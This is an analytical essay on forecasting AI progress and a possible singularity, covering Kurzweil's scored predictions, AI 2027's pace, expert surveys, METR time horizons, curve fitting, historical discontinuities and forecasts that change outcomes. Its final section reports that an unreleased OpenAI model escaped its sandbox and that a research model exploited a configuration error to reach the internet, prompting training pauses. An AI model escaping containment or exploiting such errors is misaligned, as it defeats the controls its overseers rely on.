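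Kurzweil's accuracy score depends partly on how his predictions are counted. For example, he wrote that intelligent roads would be in use, mainly for long-distance travel, but that local roads would still be mostly conventional. A volunteer marked the first half false and the second half true, which scores 50% if they count as two predictions but probably fails if they count as one. Armstrong counted 172 predictions for 2009, whereas Kurzweil counted 147.

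The engineer Dan Luu was much stricter in *Futurist predictions*. He graded a list of Kurzweil's predictions from Wikipedia, which an admirer had cited in support of the 86%, and gave Kurzweil 7%. Other well-known futurists scored no higher than 10%. Luu gave the economist Bryan Caplan 100%, but noted that Caplan mostly makes very conservative predictions and bets against rash ones.

A forecaster can therefore score a high percentage by choosing easy questions. The prediction for 2019 that volunteers rated most accurate was that a human underclass would remain an issue, but they unanimously rejected several predictions about virtual reality that almost nobody would have made by chance. Measuring Kurzweil's skill would require comparing his predictions with other people's answers to the same questions in 1999, which nobody collected. Armstrong thought that even 30% was well above chance for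 such specific claims, and called Kurzweil "an acceptable prognosticator, with very poor self-assessment".

Some of the volunteers probably didn't know enough about technology that was already on sale, as Kurzweil's defenders can argue. But this would explain the whole gap between 86% and 42% only if it changed the verdict on more than two-fifths of the predictions.

Others say that Kurzweil is right about what will happen but too early. If his changes arrive ten years late, his date for human-level AI moves from 2029 to 2039. If they take twice as long as he expects, counting from his 2005 book, it moves to 2053. But his scores mix very different subjects. A commenter on *Assessing Kurzweil* noted in 2020 that he had done much better on software, such as speech recognition and translation, than on hardware and biology. His overall record is therefore a poor guide to his date for AI, though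 a better one to his medical predictions. In 2001 he expected that within ten years, medicine would add more than a year to people's remaining life expectancy every year. By 2016, according to Luu, he had postponed this by 18 years, to 2029.

### AI 2027 at two-thirds speed

The authors of *AI 2027* wrote precise figures into their scenario so that people could check them. In early 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo compared the figures for 2025 with what had happened and estimated that AI was progressing at about 65% of the scenario's pace. In July the group revised this to about 75%. The scenario reaches superintelligence about 32 months after its publication in April 2025. At 65% of that pace it would take 49 months, until spring 2029, and at 75% it would take 43 months, until late 2028. (The actual date also depends on whether the pace changes, as both authors expected it to.)

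This score also depends on how the predictions are averaged. Lifland and Kokotajlo averaged across categories such as revenue, computing power and test results. Averaging the individual predictions would have given 75% from the start, but seven of the fifteen concerned computing power, and they didn't want one subject to count for nearly half. The result for METR's time horizons varied even more, depending on the baseline. Horizons at 80% success had grown at 66% of the pace shown in their group's published graph, but that graph contained an error. Compared with a typical model run in which AI replaced programmers in March 2027, horizons had grown at 104% of the predicted pace.

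The individual results were mixed:

| Measure | *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software faults, by mid-2025 | 85%, up from 72% | 74.5% |
| OpenAI's yearly revenue rate | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company's value reaches $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's advantage over its rivals | 3–9 months | 0–2 months |

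The lowest mark was for how much AI speeds up AI research. The graders at Second Thoughts say this is mostly because they now think AI was helping less at the starting point, in early 2025, than they had believed. The low mark is therefore weak evidence of how quickly the speed-up grew after that.

The scenario was also never quite the authors' central forecast. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said the scenario's dates were close to Daniel Kokotajlo's median when the team began writing. By publication Kokotajlo's median had moved later, and the subtitle of Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* was "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated". Lifland was more cautious still, and in early 2026 he expected AI to automate all coding only in the early 2030s. Readers could understandably take the title for the authors' best guess, but we should judge the authors by the medians they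 stated.

### Who expected too little?

Kokotajlo published an earlier scenario in 2021, covering the years up to 2026. Astral Codex Ten, whose author helped write *AI 2027*, praises the 2021 scenario highly but lists some misses. Although Kokotajlo is known for forecasting early dates, he predicted two events too late. He expected the United States to restrict chip exports to China in mid-2024 and AI to beat people at the board game Diplomacy in 2025, but both happened in late 2022. He also expected a rise in AI propaganda that did not happen.

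Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, made a larger underestimate. Her 2020 model estimated when companies could afford enough computing to train AI that would transform the economy, and her median was about 2050. A later review, quoted in a comment on Lifland and Kokotajlo's grading, found that she had been close on spending and the price of computing but had assumed that algorithms would become 30% more efficient each year. The actual figure was about 200%. Over five years, training becomes nearly four times as efficient at 30% a year and 243 times as efficient at 200%. Cotra had relied heavily on progress at one fairly easy image-recognition task, and had said she was least certain about this part of the model.

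The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys a panel of AI experts and a group of superforecasters, people who have done exceptionally well in forecasting tournaments, mostly on political questions. In a survey that opened on 20 April 2026, it asked both groups how long METR's 80% time horizon would be by the end of the year. It was then 1.5 hours. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a median forecast of 3.4 hours among the experts and 3.5 among the superforecasters. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

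Going from 1.5 to 3.4 hours by the end of December requires a doubling about every seven months. The median expert's answer was therefore in line with METR's trend since 2019, even though the recent doubling time was closer to four months. The institute has concluded that the median expert is probably underestimating progress substantially. This is good evidence about forecasts of test results but weaker evidence about forecasts of human-level AI, because someone could underestimate progress on software tasks and still be right that automating other work will take decades.

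Experts have not always erred in this direction. In 2016 AI Impacts asked researchers when AI would reach milestones such as winning the World Series of Poker. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* found that they expected six milestones too early and six too late. Their Brier score, the average squared difference between a forecast probability and the outcome (1 if the event happened, 0 if not), was 0.21. Lower is better, and always answering 50% gives 0.25, so they did slightly better than uninformed guessing. Multiplying or dividing all their predicted waiting times by 1.5 would have made the score worse.

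Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* found that forecasters overestimated AI's 2025 test scores, and that those who expected human-level AI before 2030 tended to make more aggressive forecasts. Lifland and Kokotajlo add that forecasters in the same survey underestimated the leading AI companies' combined revenue by about half.

A single failure can also be hard to interpret. *2025 in AI predictions* marks as false a forecast by Aidan McLau, who gave a 60% chance that one of OpenAI's o-series models would solve a Millennium Prize problem in 2025. If Alpöge's proof of the Riemann hypothesis holds, AI helped solve such a problem less than a year after the deadline, although the AI came from a different company. Someone who says 60% should also be wrong two times in five, so we would need many such forecasts from McLau to judge him.

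Rodney Brooks's predictions are easier to check than most sceptics'. At the start of 2018 he published dated predictions about AI, robots, self-driving cars and space travel, and he has scored them every year since. In *Predictions Scorecard, 2023 January 01*, Brooks (2023) explains that he predicted each event would happen "by" a date, "no earlier than" a date, or "not in my lifetime", which he defines as not before 2050. By January 2023, he had counted 14 predictions as correct.

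But Brooks counts "no earlier than 2019" as correct once 2018 ends without the event, even if it doesn't happen until 2090. A cautious forecaster can be right many times this way, just as an enthusiast can by predicting that computers will get faster. Brooks's predictions that also give a latest date are more informative, because they can be wrong if the event comes too early or too late.

### One survey, two answers

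In October 2023, AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published in leading AI conferences and journals. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, reports very different median dates for two events that are almost the same. Some respondents were asked when unaided machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls human-level machine intelligence. Their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047. Others were asked when machines would be able to do every occupation better and more cheaply than human workers, which the survey calls full automation of labour, and their combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2116.

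A job is made up of tasks, so a machine that can do every task can do every job. Full automation of labour in this sense therefore cannot come later than human-level machine intelligence, yet the researchers put it 69 years later. Slow adoption can't explain the gap if they followed the instructions, because both questions were about what machines could do, not whether anyone would use them.

The word "occupation" may have made people think of nurses, judges or priests, while "task" may suggest something small and well defined. The researchers asked about occupations also had to consider particular jobs first, including AI researcher, which may have reminded them how much a job involves. Different people answered the two questions, so few individually contradicted themselves. But if researchers had settled views on the date, a change of wording would not have moved the median so far. Many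 probably made up an answer on the spot, and newspapers quoting 2047 more often than 2116 is not a good reason to prefer it.

The answers also change quickly. In a similar survey in 2022, the date for human-level machine intelligence was 2060. That date moved 13 years earlier in the year after OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the 2023 survey is now three years old.

The survey also gave a 10% chance of human-level machine intelligence by 2027. A straight line from there to 50% in 2047 gives roughly 16% by the end of 2030. The survey gave full automation of labour a 10% chance by 2037, so the chance by 2030 must be below 10%.

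### Current expectations

The Forecasting Research Institute's panel made its latest AGI forecasts in April and May 2026. Its definition of AGI was demanding, requiring AI to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel would agree such AI existed before 2100. Assuming it arrives by then, the median forecast was 2050 among experts and 2047 among superforecasters.

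The experts' median date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives this century, and their median estimate of the chance of that is 80%. If we combine the two medians, the overall chance of AGI by 2050 is half of 80%, or 40%. People often misread such a date as a 50% chance.

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) cites evidence that superforecasters keep performing well for several years. But that evidence comes from geopolitical questions, most of which resolve fairly soon, so it supports their forecast for next December much more than the one for 2047.

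Forecasters have also changed their minds a great deal. In a 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI existed, and a 20.5% chance that he would by 2050. The experts who took part, many of whom worked on risks other than AI, gave 3% and 45.5%. In 2026, by contrast, the superforecasters' median was three years earlier than the experts'. The questions and participants differed between the two years, so we can't measure the shift exactly.

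Forecasters on Metaculus, a site where anyone can take part, give much earlier dates. In late July 2026, their median for "weakly general AI" was August 2028, from about 1,800 forecasters. To qualify, a single system must pass a kind of Turing test, do well on a language test and a mathematics exam, and learn an old video game. The median for the "first general AI system" was October 2032, from about 1,900 forecasters. That system must pass a longer and harder Turing test, answer expert questions, write programs and assemble a complicated model car from its instructions. The car task makes this standard harder to meet than most definitions of human-level AI, which cover only intellectual tasks.

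| Forecasters | Collected | Event | Median date | Chance before 2031 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus | July 2026 | Weakly general AI | 2028 | More than 50% |
| Metaculus | July 2026 | First general AI system, including robotics | 2032 | Less than 50% |
| Superforecasters | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the institute's definition | 2047, if before 2100 | Less than 50% |
| AI experts | April–May 2026 | AGI, by the institute's definition | 2050, if before 2100 | Less than 40% |
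| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every task | 2047 | About 16%, by interpolation |
| AI researchers | October 2023 | Machines better and cheaper at every occupation | 2116 | Less than 10% |
| Superforecasters | 2022 | Bostrom affirms AGI | After 2050 | 1% |

None of these questions is about a singularity. Someone could accept the Metaculus date of 2028 and still expect a system that passes the four tests to change little.

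The forecasts also rest on different assumptions. Respondents to the 2023 survey were told to assume that science would continue without major disruption, and the AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 likewise assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. Metaculus asks when the systems it describes will actually appear, so its forecasters have to allow for wars, new laws and pauses. If governments or companies halt the largest training runs for two years, Metaculus forecasters should change their date, but the survey respondents could say their assumption had failed.

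## Can the date of a break with past trends be forecast at all?

Forecasters can use a trend to work out when a measured quantity will reach a given level, as long as whatever drives the trend stays the same. A singularity would be a change in the process itself, and forecasters can't use the trend to find the level at which that change will happen. To forecast a date, they need another way to find that level, and nobody has a reliable one for AI.

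### When a trend can date a threshold

Suppose a pond cools by one degree an hour. Someone who has watched it go from 20 °C to 10 °C can predict that ice will start to form in about ten hours, but only if they already know that water freezes at 0 °C, which they couldn't learn from the readings so far. Once the pond starts to freeze, the water stops cooling at the old rate, and extending the trend no longer gives the right temperature.

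*Discontinuous progress in history* (Grace, 2020) gives the first intercontinental ballistic missile as a real example. Such a missile is unpowered for most of its flight, so it must start fast to go far. Crossing the Atlantic at its narrowest requires a speed of roughly 7,000 knots, far above that of any plane of the time. Rockets were also improving faster than planes. Grace points out that anyone watching both trends could have predicted a sudden jump in the speed of delivering weapons once rockets became fast enough to cross the ocean. In 1957 the shortest delivery time between Moscow and New York fell from about 14 hours to 24 minutes.

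The threshold for missiles came from physics, but no comparable law determines the time horizon AI needs before it can take over AI research. METR (2026) warns that doubling the time horizon does not double the degree of automation. Even if people have to step in half as often, the AI's failures will probably be more complicated and take longer to fix. Estimating how much longer time horizons speed up research would require measuring how long people spend writing prompts, waiting for answers, checking them and coding by hand.

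The date can move by years depending on the threshold. A forum analysis, *METR’s data can’t distinguish between trajectories*, fits an exponential to METR's results and gets a one-month horizon in September 2028, but a 125-year horizon only in July 2032. Another post, *Is METR Underestimating LLM Time Horizons?*, replaces the fixed 50% mark with the task length up to which AI is more reliable than the people METR timed. On this measure, horizons doubled every 1.9 months, and AI would match people in roughly 2026 or 2027.

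A doubling should also represent the same improvement at every point on the scale, but for time horizons it doesn't. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 AI systems. They found that tasks of 2 minutes and of 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI, while outside that range difficulty rises steadily with length. Increasing the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than increasing it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. Leading models crossed this range between 2023 and 2025, so the growth in their horizons in those years exaggerates how much they improved. But horizons have kept growing at least as fast since then, so the trend does not depend only on growth within that range.

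The best remedy is an explicit model that lets readers see and change every premise, including the threshold. Tadepalli, for example, assumes that time horizons double every 131 days, the rate since 2023, rather than every 196 days, the rate since 2019. He chose the later period because it better covers the time in which researchers have used leading AI systems in their work. A reader who trusts the longer record can use the slower rate instead. But the threshold in an explicit model can still be wrong, and nobody can check it until AI has crossed it.

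### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

The process behind a trend can also change by slowing down. A logistic curve with ceiling L follows

dx/dt = kx(1 − x/L),

so its percentage growth rate is k(1 − x/L). An exponential grows at the constant rate k. When x is at 1% of the ceiling, the logistic growth rate is 99% of the exponential one, and at 10% of the ceiling it is still 90%. It has fallen to half by the inflection point, halfway to the ceiling, where the yearly gains stop getting bigger and start to shrink.

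The table starts both curves at 1% of the ceiling and counts time in doublings of the exponential.

| Doublings of the exponential | Exponential, as a share of the ceiling | Logistic, as a share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1% | 1% |
| 2 | 4% | 3.9% |
| 4 | 16% | 14% |
| 5 | 32% | 24% |
| 6 | 64% | 39% |
| 7 | 128% | 56% |
| 10 | 1,024% | 91% |

The exponential passes the ceiling after seven doublings, which would take just over two years at four months each. For the first four doublings, the curves are close enough that ordinary measurement error would hide the difference. Even after seven, they differ only by a factor of 2.3, and METR's confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 allows a larger error than that in either direction.

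A real process need not follow the logistic formula either. Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues (2021), in *Sigmoids behaving badly*, describe S-shaped curves that are exactly exponential until halfway to the ceiling, so nobody could work out the ceiling from the first half, even with perfect measurements. They also simulated two epidemics, each with a small group that catches the disease quickly and a large group that behaves differently. The case numbers matched for 18 days and then diverged sharply. Early figures for a new technology can be just as misleading if its first users are unlike everyone else.

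People who fit S-curves to such data tend to predict a slowdown too soon. In 1956 the geologist M. King Hubbert predicted that world oil production would peak between 1985 and 2000. Others have forecast an imminent peak ever since, while production has kept rising. A paper from July 2020 predicted a worldwide total of about 14 million COVID-19 infections, but within about a year there had been at least ten times as many. Sandberg and colleagues explain that before the inflection point, the estimated ceiling tends to be about twice the latest value, and they recommend treating it as a lower bound. The review *Forecasting* (2020) likewise advises choosing the fit with the highest ceiling. Sandberg and colleagues credit this advice to Theodore Modis, though his own ceilings were far too low.

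Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted a logistic curve to METR's time horizons and put the inflection point at 6 June 2025. METR estimated horizons of around two hours for the models released just before and after that date, which implies that the curve would level off at about four hours. But Claude Opus 4.6 reached 12 hours in February 2026, the month the paper appeared. METR had changed its tasks in January, but this explains only a small part of the rise. The logistic curve fitted the earlier data better than METR's exponential partly because Ge and colleagues measured errors in minutes, while METR measured them as ratios. In minutes, a 20% error on a two-hour horizon (24 minutes) outweighs a 50% error on a four-minute horizon (two minutes), so the latest few models largely determine the logistic fit.

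Ge and colleagues prefer a model that multiplies two logistic curves, one for a language model's basic ability and one for its ability to reason step by step. Growth looks exponential as long as a new technique takes off when the last one levels off. The model stays close to METR's seven-month trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. Both the model and the trend were too low well before then. Seven months after GPT-5, the trend implied a horizon of about seven hours on METR's newer tasks, but METR put Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more. A model with a higher ceiling could also fit the new figures, so these count against the predicted timing but do not show that growth will continue. Ge and colleagues mainly wanted to show how fragile exponential forecasts are, and they still thought continued exponential growth was plausible.

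*METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* supports them on that point. It fits four curves to METR's results: an exponential, two that can grow faster than an exponential, and one with a ceiling. All four match the past results about equally well but give different forecasts.

| Curve | One-month horizon | 125-year horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | September 2028 | July 2032 |
| Power law | January 2028 | June 2030 |
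| Quadratic | November 2027 | December 2029 |
| Levelling off | Almost never | Almost never |

A commenter objected that METR has data going back to 2019, and that some of these shapes would fit the older models badly. The author then refitted the curves to all the data and got much the same result. The author also tried a curve that reaches infinity on a particular date. The fit started from a guess about that date and used the data to correct it, but the corrected date was practically the same as the guess. METR's measurements therefore contain almost no information about whether or when a mathematical singularity will occur.

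With so many curves, a forecaster should give probabilities for a range of dates, but those probabilities depend heavily on the weight given to each curve. On the exponential curve, a 125-year horizon by the end of 2030 is very unlikely, because the 95% range starts in June 2031. On the two accelerating curves, it is more likely than not. Someone who gives the accelerating curves a combined weight of 20% can't put the probability much above 20%, while someone who gives them 80% can put it above one half. The data do not determine the weights, and it is hard to prove a distribution wrong from a single outcome.

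### Which past cases are comparable?

Forecasters can also ignore the details of AI and ask how often similar things have happened before. AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), last updated in 2020, examined 38 historical trends to find out how often technologies improve abruptly. The researchers collected suspected jumps from their own knowledge, online searches and other people's suggestions, then looked for data to measure them. They defined a discontinuity by how many years of progress at the previous rate arrived at once. For example, if a measure had been rising by two a year, stood at 600 five years ago and now stands at 800, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, so the discontinuity is 95 years.

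They found 88 jumps worth more than ten years of progress at the past rate. Of these, 14 were worth at least a century and departed clearly from the earlier trend, and those 14 came from ten events. The causes in the table are partly Grace's guesses.

| Event | What jumped | Years of progress | Apparent cause |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pyramid of Djoser, about 2650 BC | Tallest structure | Over 1,000 | Start of a burst of pyramid building |
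| First transatlantic telegraph, 1858 | Speed of a short message | About 2,100 | Telegraphy replaced ships |
| The ship *Great Eastern*, 1858 | Ship size | About 400 | One engineer's ambition |
| Second transatlantic telegraph, 1866 | Speed of a short message | About 1,300 | The first cable had soon failed |
| Paris Gun, 1918 | Altitude | About 230 | The army gave up accuracy for range |
| First non-stop transatlantic flight, 1919 | Speed across the ocean | About 350 | Planes could finally fly far enough |
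| George Washington Bridge, 1931 | Longest span | Over 100 | New design theory and a valuable crossing |
| Nuclear weapons, 1945 | Energy for a given weight | About 7,000 | New physics and enormous spending |
| Intercontinental missile, 1957 | Speed of delivering weapons | About 500 | Rockets could finally fly far enough |
| A ceramic superconductor, 1987 | Highest working temperature | 140 | A surprising class of materials |

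Planes and rockets had been improving for years before they could cross an ocean, so that progress appeared in ocean-crossing records all at once. AI could cause a similar jump if companies let it run research by itself only once it is reliable enough. Years of steady improvement might then raise research output within months. Someone tracking AI's reliability might see the jump coming, but would still need to know what level of reliability companies require.

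About a third of the trends contained at least one of these large, clear jumps. This is at best a loose upper bound for technology in general, because AI Impacts chose trends that seemed likely to contain jumps. Neither of the two AI trends, in chess and image recognition, had one. The image-recognition record includes the 2012 neural network whose success set off the current AI boom, so a technique can transform a field without producing a large jump on the field's usual test. Printing also transformed book production without a large jump in the number of books. That number had been doubling every 104 years, and soon after the press was invented it was doubling every 43.

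A change like that in the growth rate is closer to a singularity than a single jump is. Grace noticed that 15 of the trends had at least one sharp change in growth rate, and in 14 of those, a change coincided with a jump. She called this a quick observation that needed checking. If the pattern is confirmed, a sudden jump in AI would be a reason to expect further fast progress.

The *Great Eastern* also shows how much the size of a jump depends on the curve one expects. It was about 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in the size of British warships. But a hyperbola fits the warships better, and on that curve the *Great Eastern* was only 11 to 13 years early. The hyperbola reached infinity in the late 1860s, but by many measures nobody built a ship larger than the *Great Eastern* for about forty years.

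The post *a prior for technological discontinuities* tries to avoid AI Impacts' selection problem by taking 50 technologies from a Wikipedia list. The author judged that 12 had a big discontinuity and assumed that about a third of those, or roughly one in ten of all the technologies, would pass AI Impacts' stricter test. For AI, the author raised this to a 30% chance of a large jump at some point, with a 2% chance each year if one is going to happen, but admitted that the adjustment was unprincipled. One commenter thought such counts almost useless because coronavirus cases, for example, can follow a smooth curve and still take nearly everyone by surprise. The commenter would ask instead whether the effects are sudden for the people who have to respond.

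"Past technologies" is only one possible comparison class. Another is "past growth transitions", such as the coming of farming and industry in Robin Hanson's history of the economy. A third is "failed AI promises". The odds for the four years from 2027 to 2030 vary widely:

| Comparison class | Event | How to count | Chance in 2027–2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past technologies | Large, clear jump in one trend | AI Impacts' average of 0.001 a year | 0.4% |
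| Past technologies, adjusted for AI | Large, clear jump in AI | 30% × 2% a year | 2.4% |
| Past growth transitions | New, much faster growth | Two in about 12,000 years | 0.07% |
| Past growth transitions | New, much faster growth | One in the next century, as Hanson weakly suggested | About 4% |
| Failed AI promises | Human-level AI | No success in 70 years | About 5% |

The last row uses Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for estimating the probability of an event that has never happened. After n years without success, the probability of success within the next m years is m/(n + m + 1), which here is 4/75. The rule treats 2027 the same as 1967, even though AI now writes most of the code at some AI companies.

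The rows do not all describe the same event, but the two for growth transitions do. Those two differ by a factor of more than fifty because one counts calendar years and the other assumes that history is speeding up. AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* puts the default chance of a large jump quite low and finds the arguments for treating AI as an exception uncompelling, "but not decisively so".

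A sensible forecaster would try several reference classes and then adjust for what we know about AI. But two people who agree completely about the evidence can still disagree about 2030 if they started with different classes. Suppose recent progress is ten times as likely in a world where human-level AI arrives by 2030 as in one where it doesn't. That evidence raises a starting probability of 5% to about 34%, but raises one of 0.4% to only about 4%.

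### What should be visible in 2027 and 2028?

Intermediate indicators let us test a forecast before its final date. The table lists some for the next two years, assuming GPT-6 Astra really could do week-long work tasks in September 2026.

| Claim | What should be visible | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Time horizons double every four months | 50% success at month-long software tasks by mid-2027 and at six-month tasks by spring 2028 | Month-long tasks still out of reach at the end of 2028 |
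| A superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027 | A leading company hands most research decisions to AI, and its progress speeds up | People still supply most of the key ideas in 2028 |
| AI can design its own successor by December 2028 | A leading model that AI designed without human help | Staff still choose the main experiments |
| The largest economic effects take decades | Productivity in rich countries grows at about its usual rate through 2028, however good AI becomes | Growth several times faster for two or three years in a row |

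An indicator helps settle a dispute only if the two sides expect different results. Suppose a believer thinks there is a 90% chance that AI will manage month-long tasks by the end of 2027, and a sceptic thinks there is an 80% chance. If AI manages them, the odds in favour of the believer's view rise by only an eighth. If it doesn't, the odds halve. Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor could also accept that AI can do month-long software tasks without conceding anything, because their argument is about how slowly organisations change.

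Some forecasts can't be settled on their own dates. Jack Clark predicted that people and AI would make a Nobel-winning discovery in April 2027, but Nobel committees often wait decades to recognise a discovery. Even the unusually quick prize for DeepMind's work on predicting protein structures came about four years after the breakthrough. Ray Kurzweil's bet with Mitch Kapor on the Turing test has much clearer terms, but even if Kurzweil lost, he would still count a pass a few years late in his favour.

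Even a numerical indicator can be ambiguous. METR estimated one leading model's horizon at 80% success to be 42 minutes. *METR's data can't distinguish between trajectories* estimates it at about 110 minutes for a task of typical difficulty for its length, but about 5 minutes for a task picked at random, because some tasks are far harder than others of the same length and pull down the average success rate. A bet that AI will reach "a one-month horizon at 80%" therefore has to name the tasks and the method in advance. The paper's exponential trend reaches that horizon in February 2029 for a typical task and in October 2030 for a random one.

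If forecasters write such terms before the results come in, they can't easily change them afterwards. But an indicator helps to date a singularity only if we know how the two are related. AI could pass every software test in the table and still lack some ability on which further progress depends, or the process could change before AI reaches the expected mark.

### Forecasts that change their own outcome

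Unlike a forecast of ice on a pond, a forecast about AI can change the outcome because people react to it. Sandberg and colleagues mention the same problem in epidemics. If a frightening forecast persuades people to stay at home and fewer fall ill, the forecast will look too gloomy even though it served its purpose.

METR's chart may have worked both for and against the trend it shows. Nguyen and Fithian presume that it convinced many people that investments in AI would pay off, which would bring in money for more computing power and help the trend continue. They also write that it helped start calls for a slowdown before the idea became front-page news in the United States in the summer of 2026. Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of neural networks, and Senator Bernie Sanders were among those calling for one.

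OpenAI then paused some of its work twice. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reported that in August the company paused frontier training and moved resources to safety after an unreleased model escaped from its sandbox, an environment meant to contain it. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* gave a second reason, early evidence that its next model might have reached the company's critical level for cyberattack skills. In September OpenAI again paused training of its most capable models, after a research model used a configuration error to get limited access to the internet. Training resumed on 1 October with tighter security and no internet access, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

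These pauses were reactions to incidents, with no evidence that a forecast caused them. They also had little direct effect on the trend. The September pause lasted 11 days, according to The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*. If time horizons double every four months and all progress had stopped for those 11 days, horizons would be about 6% shorter than otherwise. A year-long halt at every leading company would leave them at an eighth of what they would have been. The 2026 pauses matter more as evidence that a company will stop when its models alarm it, a possibility that extrapolating a curve leaves out.

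A strong enough reaction can make it impossible to publish a correct forecast. Suppose superhuman AI has a 60% chance of arriving by 2030 if governments do nothing, and a 20% chance if they slow development down. Suppose also that they slow it down whenever an official forecast is 50% or higher. Publishing 60% then makes the true probability 20%, while publishing 20% makes it 60%. No figure comes out right. If governments react more gradually, so that the chance of a slowdown equals the published probability p, there is a consistent answer:

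p = 0.6(1 − p) + 0.2p,

which gives p = 43%. A forecaster could find that figure only by predicting how governments will react as well as how AI will develop.

A conditional forecast, such as "60% without a slowdown and 20% with one", can be correct whatever governments do after reading it. However, the condition has to be precise. The AI Futures Project's forecast for 2027 assumes that nobody deliberately slows development by much. An eleven-day halt at one company would hardly count, but a three-month halt at two might. A better condition would specify how long a slowdown must last and how many companies it must involve.

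If a slowdown happens, nobody will find out whether the 60% was right. A government planning for 2030 also needs to know how likely a slowdown is. The cases with and without a slowdown may also differ in more than policy. OpenAI stopped because its models had become capable enough to escape, so companies may be most likely to pause when AI is advancing fastest. Superhuman AI might then be more likely to arrive by 2030 in worlds with pauses than in those without, even if every pause delays it.
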